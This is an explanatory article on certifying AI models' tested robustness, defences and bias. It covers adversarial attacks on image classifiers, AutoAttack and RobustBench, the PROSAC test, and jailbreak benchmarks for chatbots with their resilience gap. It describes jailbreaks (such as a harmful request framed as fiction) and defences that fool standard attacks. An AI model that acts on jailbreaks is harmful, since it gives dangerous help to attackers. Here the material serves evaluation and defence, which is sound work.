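# Public certificates for AI models: stating tested robustness, defences and bias

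## What an AI model certificate is and where the idea comes from

An AI model certificate is a signed public statement by an independent assessor of how a named version of an AI model performed in specified tests. The assessor attacks the model, measures how much the attacks reduce its accuracy, and reports the result along with the defences in place and the groups of people for whom the model works less well. Other industries have long had similar certificates. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, mention Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies products for electrical and fire safety, and the Common Criteria, a scheme for the security of computer products. The idea of certifying AI models developed between 2018 and 2021, in a few research papers and one small country's national scheme. Certificates matter most for consumer-facing models, meaning those that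 members of the public use directly or that make decisions about them in a consumer product.

### Models, attacks and accuracy

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote. Some models classify things, such as whether a photograph shows a stop sign or whether a face matches a passport. Others, such as chatbots, generate text. The developer makes the model and the deployer offers it to users in a product, and they may be different companies. A tester measures a classifier by running it on a test set, which is a collection of cases with known right answers that were not used in training. The share it gets right is its clean accuracy, where "clean" means that nobody is attacking the model.

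An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) describes how changes too small for a person to see can make a model give whatever wrong answer the attacker wants. It also describes attacks that poison the training data and attacks that steal information about the model by observing its outputs for different inputs. An attacker targeting a chatbot usually uses ordinary language. A jailbreak is user input intended to make a model break its own safety rules, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as a scene in a novel.

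How well a model withstands an attack depends on the attacker. The threat model states what the attacker is assumed to know, what they can change and what resources they have. Someone with a full copy of the model and a week of computing time will do more damage than someone who can only send it a few hundred pictures. Suppose a model classifies 92 of 100 test images correctly, but only 55 after an attacker alters them within the limits of the threat model. Its accuracy under attack is 55 percent, and its accuracy drop is 37 percentage points. A stronger attacker would cause a larger drop in the same model, so readers need to know the threat model to interpret the figure.

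### What separates certification from its neighbours

Assessors take their vocabulary from the international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), which defines certification as third-party attestation. Attestation means issuing a statement that something meets specified requirements. The third party is a person or organisation that is independent of the product's provider and has no interest in the product as a user.

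When the provider issues the same statement about its own product, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. The activity still counts as first-party if an outside consultant does the work on the company's behalf and under its control. An audit is the gathering and weighing of evidence, and it may lead to a certificate or to a report that only the company reads. A benchmark score is the result of a test, which anyone can run and publish without answering for it. A licence is permission from an authority to sell or operate something, which a certificate alone does not give. A certificate is not a warranty either, since under the standard an attestation does not by itself carry a contractual or legal guarantee.

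This vocabulary does not quite fit the certificate described here. Certification in the ISO/IEC sense confirms that a product fulfils the requirements. A statement that a model loses 37 points under a given attack is a measurement, and the reader has to decide whether that loss is tolerable. The standard allows for this because claims can be assessed as well as products. An assessor can therefore certify that the published figures are true and that the tests followed the published procedure. Whoever runs the scheme may also set a pass mark.

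The word "certification" also has two other common uses in AI, and neither produces a figure for how a model fares in tests.

One kind of certificate, the management-system certificate, covers how a company runs its work. According to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), a page by the former international association of accreditation bodies, people most often connect certification with ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, the standards for how a company manages quality and its effect on the environment. ISO/IEC 42001 is the counterpart for AI. A company can hold this certificate while one of its models fails badly under attack, because the certificate covers how the company manages its AI work. Management-system certification is easy to confuse with certification of the AI systems themselves. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), written while ISO/IEC 42001 was still in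 preparation, called it both a management-system standard and a pathway to certifying AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on conformity assessment by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, lists four different standards for the organisations that do the assessing, one each for management systems, products, laboratory testing and inspection. A certificate of tested performance belongs with products and testing.

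The other use is mathematical. Researchers speak of "certified robustness" when they can prove that no input change below a stated size alters a model's answer. This robustness guarantee is a property of the model and the proof, and it needs no assessor.

### Why buyers need one

The economic case for certificates is that buyers cannot judge quality for themselves. Cihon and colleagues identify two problems. Before buying, a customer cannot tell which supplier is good (the selection problem), and after buying, the customer cannot tell whether the supplier is keeping its promises (the monitoring problem). Arnold and colleagues connect this to the "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's account of markets in which only the seller knows the quality. Buyers who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one will offer an average price for either. Owners of sound cars find that price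 too low and stop selling, which lowers the average quality and then the price. Similarly, a developer who spends heavily on making a model resist attacks gets no reward for it if customers cannot tell.

A model certificate has to deal with two kinds of hidden quality. Credence attributes show only over many observations, which an organised tester can make but a single user never will. Cihon and colleagues put fairness in this group, along with security against rare or diverse threats. Potemkin attributes cannot be seen from outside, however many observations one makes. Their examples include how thoroughly a developer tested a system before release. Assessors can measure an accuracy drop by sending inputs and counting errors, but they can describe the defences, or the testing behind them, only if the developer gives them access.

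A developer's own declaration is easier to arrange than a third-party certificate. Cihon and colleagues rate self-certification of AI systems high on feasibility but low on "symbol-substance coupling", meaning how well the certificate matches what it describes. They rate third-party certification medium on feasibility, and its coupling "high" in their table but "medium" in their discussion. These ratings are judgments, not measurements. Studies of the environmental management standard ISO 14001 provide harder evidence. They found that certified firms were more likely to have environmental management practices, and that firms with those practices improved their environmental performance more. These findings are encouraging, but they concern management systems, and the correlations may partly reflect that better-run firms seek certificates.

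Even an accurate certificate can fail if everybody meets its criteria but the criteria do not serve its purpose. Cihon and colleagues call this means-ends decoupling, and it is the second failure they describe. A certificate for resisting one obsolete attack would be an example. For inaccurate certificates, their remedies are to repeat assessments and to have assessors collect their own evidence instead of reading the applicant's paperwork.

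### Forerunners, 2018 to 2021

The earliest forerunner was a self-declaration. In August 2018, Arnold and colleagues at IBM Research proposed that suppliers of AI services publish a FactSheet, modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity that manufacturers in telecommunications and transport already use. Its questions cover purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (where the data and the model came from). One is close to the central question of a robustness certificate: "Was the service checked for robustness against adversarial attacks?" The supplier then has to describe the attacks considered, the methods and the results. Other questions ask for known examples of bias and for differences in error rates between groups. The supplier runs the tests, fills in the form and may answer "Proprietary" to some questions.

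The paper includes a completed FactSheet for an invented fingerprint-verification service. The supplier reports that it checked for two kinds of attack and that the service "passed these tests", but gives no figure. It admits that the service works less well for children and people with a history of manual labour, yet it ran its own bias check on its employees and other office workers in the building, and saw no systematic difference. It also says that no third party has tested the service. These statements could all be honest, and a buyer would still not know how often the service would wrongly reject manual workers.

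Arnold and colleagues foresaw third-party certification, though probably only for the highest-stakes uses. They worried that making outside checks compulsory before anyone knew which requirements mattered would hold back a young industry. They also thought that sufficiently precise test specifications might make third-party testing unnecessary, because customers could repeat the tests themselves. This is reasonable for the customers they had in mind, software developers who call a service from their own programs, but it does not help someone who just uses a model on a phone.

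IBM went on to make FactSheets for nearly two dozen models. From this work, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020) concluded in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* that "one size does not fit all", because a regulator and a data scientist need different facts about the same model. Their process also includes a model validator, an independent person who may test the model on different data before release. This is a step towards outside assessment, though the validator can work in the company's own risk department.

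Model cards appeared a few weeks after the first FactSheets paper and spread much further. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked developers to publish one or two pages with each model, under nine headings. These cover the model's details and version, its intended use, the groups and conditions that may affect how well it works, the measures chosen, the test data, the training data, the results, the ethical questions its developers considered, and any remaining caveats. They insisted on results by group, and by combinations of groups such as age with sex. Their card for a smile detector showed that when it labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A second card compared two versions of a program that scores comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words like "gay" and "lesbian",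 while version 5 treated such terms more evenly, so anyone choosing between them would need the card to give the version number.

None of a model card's nine headings covers deliberate attack, and the developer writes the card. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever creates it, and they wanted third-party audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people download a model. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that the cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people whom a model's outputs affect.

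The Care Label was meant to reach those other people. Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues (2021), in *The Care Label Concept*, borrowed the look of energy labels and washing instructions and graded models from A to D on accuracy, running time, memory, energy and three kinds of robustness: to corrupted images, to gradual perturbations, and to adversarial noise. Their software ran each model and measured its robustness instead of relying on the developer's word, so the Care Label was the first of the forerunners with a built-in outside test of resistance to attack.

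The grades need careful interpretation because they are relative to a comparison group of four image classifiers. MobileNetV3 earned As and Bs for robustness, while ResNet-18 got Cs and Ds and a warning against using it where safety is critical. Yet under gradual perturbation, MobileNetV3 changed its answer between successive frames 7 percent of the time, and ResNet-18 did so 8 percent of the time. In the adversarial test, the researchers looked for the largest change to the image that left accuracy practically intact. On their scale, this was about half a millionth for MobileNetV3 and an eighth of a millionth for ResNet-18, so both are fragile. Morik and colleagues conclude that neural networks of this type should stay out of safety-critical uses, which is hard to infer from a label showing an A.

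Malta put a public authority behind certification, which the research proposals lacked. Its AI Innovative Technology Arrangement, launched in summer 2020, was the world's first certification scheme for responsible AI, according to Lu and colleagues. Cihon and colleagues describe how it worked. An applicant named a responsible administrator and described how it developed and maintained the system, how the company governed itself, how the system handled failures and how it met Malta's ethical framework. Most systems also needed a software "harness" to contain specified failures and a "forensic node", a log of the system's activity stored in Malta. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority reviewed the application and an accredited auditor confirmed it. Each certificate covered one system in one use. Users would learn of certain ethical points through the terms of service, which few people read.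 The published requirements did not focus on a measured drop in accuracy.

The scheme was voluntary, and its founders expected demand from government purchasers, businesses and consumers to attract applicants. It had the most complete checking arrangement of the four, but nobody had applied when Cihon and colleagues wrote in May 2021. That was a short trial, as the scheme had been running for less than a year, during a pandemic.

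### The fields of a certificate

Each forerunner has only part of what a model certificate needs. Freiberger and Buchmann (2024), in *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, describe any certification by its content (what the assessor examined), its source (which institution backs it) and its process (how the assessment went). In a certificate of tested robustness, defences and bias, these three parts become eight fields.

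| Field | What the assessor enters | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version tested, with its intended use | Model cards |
| Attacks | Each attack tried, with its threat model | FactSheets' security questions |
| Accuracy drop | Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, and the difference | The Care Label's robustness tests |
| Defences | The protections running during the tests | Malta's harness |
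| Bias | Results by group, and known conditions that worsen them | Model cards |
| Assessor | Who tested, who signed, and who accredited them | Malta's accredited auditor |
| Date | When the tests took place and when the certificate lapses | FactSheets' dated versions |
| Limits | Attacks, uses and groups that the tests left out | Model cards' caveats |

For a chatbot, the third field needs a different measure because there is often no single right answer. Instead of the drop in accuracy, it can give the drop in the share of safe answers under jailbreaks. Lu and colleagues point out that certificates can be forged, so the signature matters for all eight fields. The assessor must also be able to take the certificate back. The ISO/IEC vocabulary provides for surveillance, meaning repeated assessment to keep a statement valid, and for suspension or withdrawal when the product no longer meets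 the requirements.

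## Attacks tested and accuracy lost: models that classify

The accuracy drop is the central entry of a certificate. It is easy to calculate for a model that sorts inputs into classes, but attacking the model effectively is hard. If an assessor uses weak attacks, the published drop will be small even for a fragile model, and a reader cannot tell from the figure that the attacks were weak. The examples here are image classifiers, for which standardised testing is well established. Chatbots need a different measure, the resilience gap.

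### Fixing the threat model

Before attacking the model, the assessor writes down what the attacker may do. For images, this is usually a limit on the distance between the original picture x and the altered picture z, written d(x, z) ≤ ε, where d is the measure of distance and ε is the attack budget. Two distances are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any colour value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value in the picture by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 3 percent. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

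The threat model also covers the attacker's knowledge and effort. A white-box attacker has a full copy of the model, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Either may get ten tries per picture or ten thousand.

The budget strongly affects the result, and people disagree about which budgets are realistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argued that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors could spot almost all the pictures that the standard attack made at that budget. This objection is fair if the product has such a detector in front of the model, but many will not. An assessor can avoid relying on one budget by testing several. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) plots accuracy under attack against budget, starting from clean accuracy at a budget of zero and falling as the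 budget grows. A certificate that gave three or four points from that curve would be much more informative than one that gave a single drop in accuracy.

### Why a bare list of attacks misleads

Most of these attacks are searches. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular in 2020, starts from the original picture and computes the model's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, pulls the picture back if it has left the permitted range, and repeats. The attack succeeds if the model's answer becomes wrong.

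The search can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size, which can make the search stall, and to the usual error measure. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of this measure rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, so the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing the model's internal scores by a constant doesn't change its answers, but for one model this restored the gradient, and the attack found far more errors.

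AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that the tester does not have to tune. Two are improved versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One uses the usual error measure. The other uses a new measure that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores, and aims at nine wrong answers in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the picture that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to a wrong answer, querying the model up to 5,000 times per picture. AutoAttack counts a picture as lost if any of the four attacks succeeds.

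Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose answers involve no randomness. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table shows four of the models, each named after the first author of the paper that proposed it. All were tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255 or very slightly less. The figures are percentages of pictures classified correctly.

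| Model | Clean | PGD, usual measure | PGD, new measure | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, 2018 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon, 2019 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao, 2020 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Pang, 2020 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

A certificate for the Pang model that listed only "PGD, 8/255" could have given the drop in accuracy as 4 points without anyone lying, although the true drop is at least 93.5 points.

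The table also shows how an attacker's knowledge of the model affects accuracy. The Madry model still classifies 53.1 percent of the pictures correctly under the black-box Square Attack, but only about 44 percent under the attacks with full access. Against the Xiao model, however, the black-box attack is the strongest of the four, because that model's gradients mislead any attack that relies on them. More knowledge therefore helps an attacker only if the attack uses it well, and an assessor with full access should still run black-box attacks.

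Measured accuracy also depends on how many times an attack is run. AutoAttack cut the Xiao model's accuracy from the reported 52.4 percent to 18.5 percent. A later test, which ran Square Attack from 30 random starts and PGD once, lowered it to 7.4 percent.

Knowing the name of an attack isn't enough to judge how strong a test was, because implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each 2,000 passes through the model per picture. They scored each implementation by how close it came to the smallest successful changes that any of them had found, with 100 percent as the best score. On CIFAR-10, with the size of a change measured as the sum of all pixel changes, the original code for one of AutoAttack's PGD variants scored 90.9 percent. The version in another software library scored 26 percent, because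 by default it restarted the search five times instead of once and used up its 2,000 passes before it could try smaller changes. On ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs in a thousand classes, the original code for the same attack scored only 39.1 percent under the ℓ∞ distance, while a library version that used a different error measure by default scored 97 percent. They also found programming errors that made some attacks crash.

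The entry for each attack should include the software and its version, the error measure, the number of steps and restarts, and the number of queries allowed per picture. Without these details, another tester cannot repeat the result or judge how hard the assessor tried.

### AutoAttack as a standard

AutoAttack quickly became the standard. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used it for a public leaderboard that now covers more than 120 models. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) still calls it the de facto standard, because a single attack often fails to measure robustness accurately. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) also treats it as the standard.

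Certification needs a standard test like AutoAttack, because results from different assessors are comparable only if the test is the same. But Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it should stay one. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that a later attack beat it on 16 of 20 defended models. Developers can also build defences, deliberately or not, that defeat AutoAttack's four attacks and no others. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes such a defence, which makes the model's internal state jump abruptly when the input changes slightly, so that attacks that follow gradients fail. Wang warned that a naive test would give a false sense of security, and built a special attack to test the defence properly.

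RobustBench publishes two figures for each model: its accuracy under AutoAttack, and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. Outsiders can submit adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. A certificate could likewise have one column for a standard test, so that readers can compare models, and another for the lowest accuracy the assessor's attacks produced, which is closer to the model's true robustness.

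### Calculating the drop

Suppose an assessor tests a model on 1,000 images. The model classifies 940 correctly when they are clean and 610 under attack. An image counts as correct under attack only if the model classifies it correctly both when clean and under every attack in the set. Clean accuracy is therefore 94 percent and accuracy under attack is 61 percent, a drop of 33 percentage points.

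Another 1,000 images from the same source would give slightly different figures. The usual 95 percent margin for a share p measured on n images is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.61 and n = 1,000, the margin is 0.030, so accuracy under attack is 61 percent, plus or minus 3 percentage points. The margin for clean accuracy is about 1.5 points.

The drop in accuracy is the share of images that the model classified correctly without the attack but wrongly under it, here 330 of 1,000. Its margin is also about 3 points. Adding the margins of the two accuracy measurements would give the wrong margin for the drop, because both measurements use the same images. Reducing the margin on accuracy under attack to 1 point would take roughly 9,100 images and more computing time, since each image has to be attacked at full strength.

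Some models have a random component and can classify the same picture differently on different runs. For these models, Croce and Hein repeated the tests five times and reported the average and the spread. A certificate should also report both, based on repeated tests.

The margin covers only the chance variation in which images were in the test. It does not account for weak attacks, which always make accuracy look too high, because a better search within the same threat model can only find more errors. The 61 percent is therefore an estimate of accuracy under these particular attacks, and an optimistic estimate of accuracy under the best possible attack. On a certificate, "at most about 61 percent" would be more careful wording than "61 percent, plus or minus 3", which suggests that the true figure is as likely to be higher as lower.

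### Where accuracy under attack stands

In April 2026, the top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.68 percent and an accuracy under attack of 73.71 percent, a drop of 20 points. An ordinary model with no defence falls from 94.78 percent to zero, and the Madry model of 2018 scored 44.04 percent under attack. Robustness has improved since 2018, but the best model on the list still misclassifies more than a quarter of the pictures under attack, in a task with only ten possible answers. The list had no entry newer than 2024, so it may lag behind the best current work.

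The runner-up shows why the second column is useful. AutoAttack alone put it at 75.28 percent, enough to rank first, but a modified attack lowered that to 73.10 percent. Further down the list, a similar correction lowered another model from 71.28 percent to 64.20 percent.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the results of 186 defended models from the leaderboard. The last column is the difference between the two averages. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

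| Test set and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy under attack (%) | Mean drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 34.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 34.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 26.4 |

The ImageNet models lose less accuracy than those in the first row, but the two drops are not comparable because the attacker had only half the budget on ImageNet.

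The drop in accuracy is also a poor way to rank models, even within one threat model. One entry on the CIFAR-10 list falls from 44.73 percent to 32.64, a drop of 12 points, compared with 20 for the leader. It has less accuracy to lose because it is wrong more than half the time before any attack. The certificate therefore has to show both accuracies next to the drop.

The drop also leaves out the accuracy lost by adding the defence. Bunzel compared each defended model's clean accuracy with that of a model of the same or a similar design trained without the defence. On average, the defended models were 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate, depending on the test set and budget. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the range was 4 to 14 points. A deployer choosing between a defended and an undefended model needs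 this figure because the loss affects users even when nobody is attacking the model.

### PROSAC: from a measurement to a pass mark

A scheme that sets a pass mark needs a rule for deciding when the evidence is good enough. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), published in the 2025 proceedings of the AI conference AAAI, provides a statistical test for this. The name stands for "provably safe certification". Unlike a plain measurement, the test shows how sure the assessor can be given a limited number of images, and it accounts for the possibility that an attacker chooses better settings than the assessor did.

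Adversarial risk here means the probability that the model classifies a picture correctly when it is clean but wrongly under the attack. In the worked example, the observed risk is 0.33. The attacker can also freely choose the attack's settings, such as the number of steps and the size of each step, from a finite list. The maximum adversarial risk, R*, is the risk under the settings that are worst for the model. The attacker cannot choose the budget ε, because no model could withstand unlimited changes to the picture.

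The pass mark depends on α, the largest acceptable risk, and ζ, the largest acceptable chance of passing a model that should fail. A model is (α, ζ)-safe under a given attack, with a fixed budget and distance, if there is at most a ζ probability of declaring R* to be at most α when it is actually higher.

Setting ζ = 0.05 means that any given unsafe model has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a model that passes has a 95 percent probability of being safe, although Feng and colleagues offer something like this as a loose paraphrase. A developer who could repeatedly resubmit the same borderline model on fresh images might well get it through eventually, so a certificate based on this test should also state the number of attempts.

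#### The test

The assessor starts by assuming that the model is unsafe, which means that at least one choice of settings gives a risk above α. This is the null hypothesis, and the data have to overturn it. The assessor needs n images that the developer did not use in training, drawn independently from the kind of data the claim is about. For each choice of settings, the assessor attacks all n images and records the observed risk r. If r is not below α, the model fails. If it is, the assessor calculates a p-value, an upper limit on the probability of seeing a risk this low if the true risk were above α. Feng and colleagues take the smaller of two limits:

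- exp(−n·h), where h = r·ln(r/α) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − r)/(1 − α));
- e (about 2.718) times the probability of at most nr failures, rounded up, in n independent trials that each fail with probability α.

The assessor then takes the largest p-value over all the settings. If it is no more than ζ, the assessor rejects the null hypothesis and the model passes. The usual correction for running many tests is not needed here. It guards against one test succeeding by luck, but this model has to pass under every choice of settings.

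#### The search for the worst settings

Trying every combination is slow, since even 100 combinations and 1,000 images require 100,000 attacks. PROSAC therefore uses a search method called GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound), which estimates the p-value for every combination and how uncertain each estimate is. In each round, it tries the combination whose p-value could plausibly be the highest, either because the estimate is high or because it is very uncertain, and then updates all the estimates.

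The search may still miss the worst settings, but Feng and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if the assessor uses a threshold stricter than ζ. This threshold gets closer to ζ as the number of rounds grows. However, they give the size of the correction only up to an unspecified constant, and it depends on how smoothly the p-value varies with the settings. An assessor could not look up the threshold to use after, say, 50 rounds, so a practical scheme would need a rule for setting it.

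They did check the search against a full grid of 100 combinations, but only for one model (ResNet-18) and one attack. Encouragingly, after enough rounds the search gave a higher p-value than the grid did, so it erred on the side of failing the model.

#### What they tested and found

The experiments tested nine models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05. Six models had ordinary training. They were three sizes of ResNet, an older design that builds up an image from local details, and three sizes of vision transformer, a newer design that relates all parts of the image to each other. The other three models had been trained on attacked pictures. Two of the attacks were white-box (PGDAttack and MomentumAttack) and two were black-box (GenAttack and BanditAttack). All four ran under the ℓ∞ distance, and PGDAttack also ran under ℓ2.

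Larger models did better than smaller ones in both families, although Feng and colleagues had expected them to be easier to fool. Vision transformers did better than ResNets. Training on attacked pictures generally helped, but it significantly reduced accuracy on clean pictures. White-box attacks did more harm than black-box attacks, even with smaller budgets. P-values generally rose as the budget grew, so a pass always applies to a particular budget.

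Under the formula with these settings, a model can still pass if the attack makes it misclassify up to roughly 80 of the 1,000 pictures. In the worked example, the attack caused 330 misclassifications, so that model would fail.

The definition of risk does not count pictures that the model gets wrong when clean. A model that is right on only 5 percent of clean pictures therefore has a risk of at most 5 percent, and could meet the 10 percent limit whatever the attack. A certification scheme would also have to require a minimum clean accuracy.

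#### The worked example with one fixed attack

A single attack with fixed settings involves no search, so a simpler formula is enough. Here r now means the observed error under attack, including images the model already misclassified when clean. In the example, r = 0.39 because the model misclassified 390 of the 1,000 images. If the true error were α or more, for any α above r, the probability of observing an error of r or lower would be at most exp(−2n(α − r)²).

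Suppose the developer wants to certify that error under this attack is below 45 percent. Then α − r = 0.06, and the formula gives exp(−7.2), or about 0.0007. This is far below 0.05, so the claim passes at the 5 percent level. For a claim of below 42 percent, α − r = 0.03 and the result is exp(−1.8), or about 0.17. This claim fails, although the measured error was only 39 percent, because a model with a true error rate of 42 percent could too easily have produced as few as 390 errors by chance.

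The lowest limit these data support is about 42.9 percent, so the developer could claim "below 43 percent". If the developer tested 10,000 images and observed the same error rate, the limit would fall to about 40.2 percent.

### Other attacks and other pictures

PROSAC's theorem covers one attack method at a time, with one budget, one distance and a finite list of settings. Feng claimed much more in an AIhub interview, *Provably safe certification for machine learning models under adversarial attacks* (2025), saying that PROSAC certifies that a model can hold up "under any kind of attack". A certificate that repeated this wording would be false.

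Talluri compared average and worst-case results across several kinds of change to the image, and found a gap of 23.5 points on leading CIFAR-10 models. Talluri also built the software that produced this figure, so the result needs repeating, but earlier work also found poor worst-case results. MultiRobustBench, which Talluri cites, tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths, and the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could pick whichever attack worked best. A model trained to resist tiny changes to every pixel may have no protection against a slight rotation or a sticker. Testing with more attacks would cover more of these cases, but not all. A robustness guarantee would rule out every attack within its stated limit on changes, but it would not cover attacks outside that limit.

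The margin of 3 points and the PROSAC guarantee also hold only if the test images resemble those the model will be given in use. Adding more images from the same source does not fix a mismatch. Suppose the 1,000 images were well-lit catalogue photographs and the product is a phone app that identifies medicines. Its users will take pictures in dim kitchens, with a thumb over part of the label. Clean accuracy on those pictures could be well below 94 percent, and accuracy under attack would be unmeasured. RobustBench tests ordinary corruptions of this kind separately, because a model that resists attacks may still misclassify pictures from a bad camera. The assessor should draw the test images from the intended use where possible, and otherwise state in the certificate's limits field where they came from.

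## Resistance to misuse: chatbots and other language models

Because a chatbot answers in free text, the assessor counts safe answers instead of correct ones, first for plain harmful requests and then for the same requests with jailbreaks. An answer is safe if it gives no harmful help. A full test can produce tens of thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so assessors usually have another language model judge them. That judge makes mistakes, so the published share of safe answers depends on the judge as well as the chatbot.

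The share of safe answers also has a loophole, because a chatbot that refused every request would score 100 percent. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The index closes the loophole by testing each model on harmful requests and on harmless ones about the same subjects. It combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, and gives refusals more weight. It would be better for a certificate to print the two shares separately, because a chatbot that refuses ordinary questions about medicines or chemistry inconveniences its users every day, whether or not anyone attacks it.

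### AILuminate: the same requests with and without jailbreaks

The resilience gap comes from the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark of MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5, a draft from October 2025. It uses 1,200 harmful requests in 12 categories, among them violent crime, hate, privacy, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. The test has five steps:

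1. The tester sends every request to the chatbot unchanged.
2. The judge reads each request with its answer and labels the answer safe or unsafe. The share of safe answers is the baseline.
3. Software rewrites every request using each of a set of publicly known jailbreaks, and the tester sends these versions too.
4. The same judge labels the new answers. It sees the original request next to each answer, so that it knows what the attacker was really after.
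5. The resilience gap is the baseline minus the share of safe answers under attack, in percentage points.

Each share also receives a grade based on how the chatbot compares with a reference model. The cut-offs in the last column come from MLCommons' public results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

| Grade | Unsafe answers, relative to the reference model | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
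| Excellent | No comparison | 0.1 or less |
| Very Good | Half as many or fewer | Up to 7.7 |
| Good | Half to one and a half times as many | 7.7 to 23.1 |
| Fair | One and a half to three times as many | 23.1 to 46.3 |
| Poor | Three times as many or more | 46.3 or more |

These cut-offs imply that the reference model answered about 15 percent of the requests unsafely. A chatbot can therefore be graded Good while giving unsafe answers to more than a fifth of harmful requests. Like the Care Label's letters, the grade shows how a model compares with others of its time.

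Goel and colleagues tested 39 open-weight text chatbots, which anyone can download. Under attack, the average share of safe answers fell from 79.89 percent to 60.07 percent, a resilience gap of about 20 points. All 39 became less safe. Twenty-nine dropped one grade, six dropped two, and none scored above Good under attack. Five models that also accept images fell further on average, from 83.25 to 57.98 percent. However, the testers tried only two jailbreaks on these models, and one of the five became safer.

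The gap was largest for hate, at 26 points, and smallest for sexual content, at 6 points. Sexual content also had the worst baseline, with only 59 percent of answers safe. As with the accuracy drop, readers therefore need both shares to interpret the gap.

Averaging over the jailbreaks hides how much damage the strongest ones do. AutoAttack counts a picture as a failure if any of its attacks succeeds, whereas AILuminate gives every jailbreak equal weight. The weakest jailbreak had almost no effect on the chatbots, and including more like it would make every chatbot look better. Yet all but one of the jailbreaks cut at least one chatbot's share of safe answers by more than 30 points. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend critically on the choice of jailbreaks. Adding the share of safe answers under the most damaging jailbreak would make the certificate entry much harder to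 inflate.

Nobody can use these results to choose a chatbot, because MLCommons withheld the names of the models, as it does for all benchmarks in development. It also keeps the jailbreaks secret. In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons promised to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with a public leaderboard, more languages and a more accurate judge. In June 2026, it still listed version 0.5 as a draft release.

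### How far to trust the judge

Goel and colleagues checked their judge against 921 items with known labels, combined with all the jailbreaks. The judge marked 17.1 percent of the unsafe answers as safe and 29.7 percent of the safe answers as unsafe. It was the best of five candidates, but MLCommons describes these error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

Errors of this size can greatly change the result. If u is the true share of unsafe answers, a judge with these error rates will mark 0.829u + 0.297(1 − u) of all answers as unsafe. Under attack, the judge marked 39.9 percent as unsafe on average, which gives u ≈ 0.19. The chatbots' true share of safe answers under attack would be about 81 percent, rather than the measured 60 percent.

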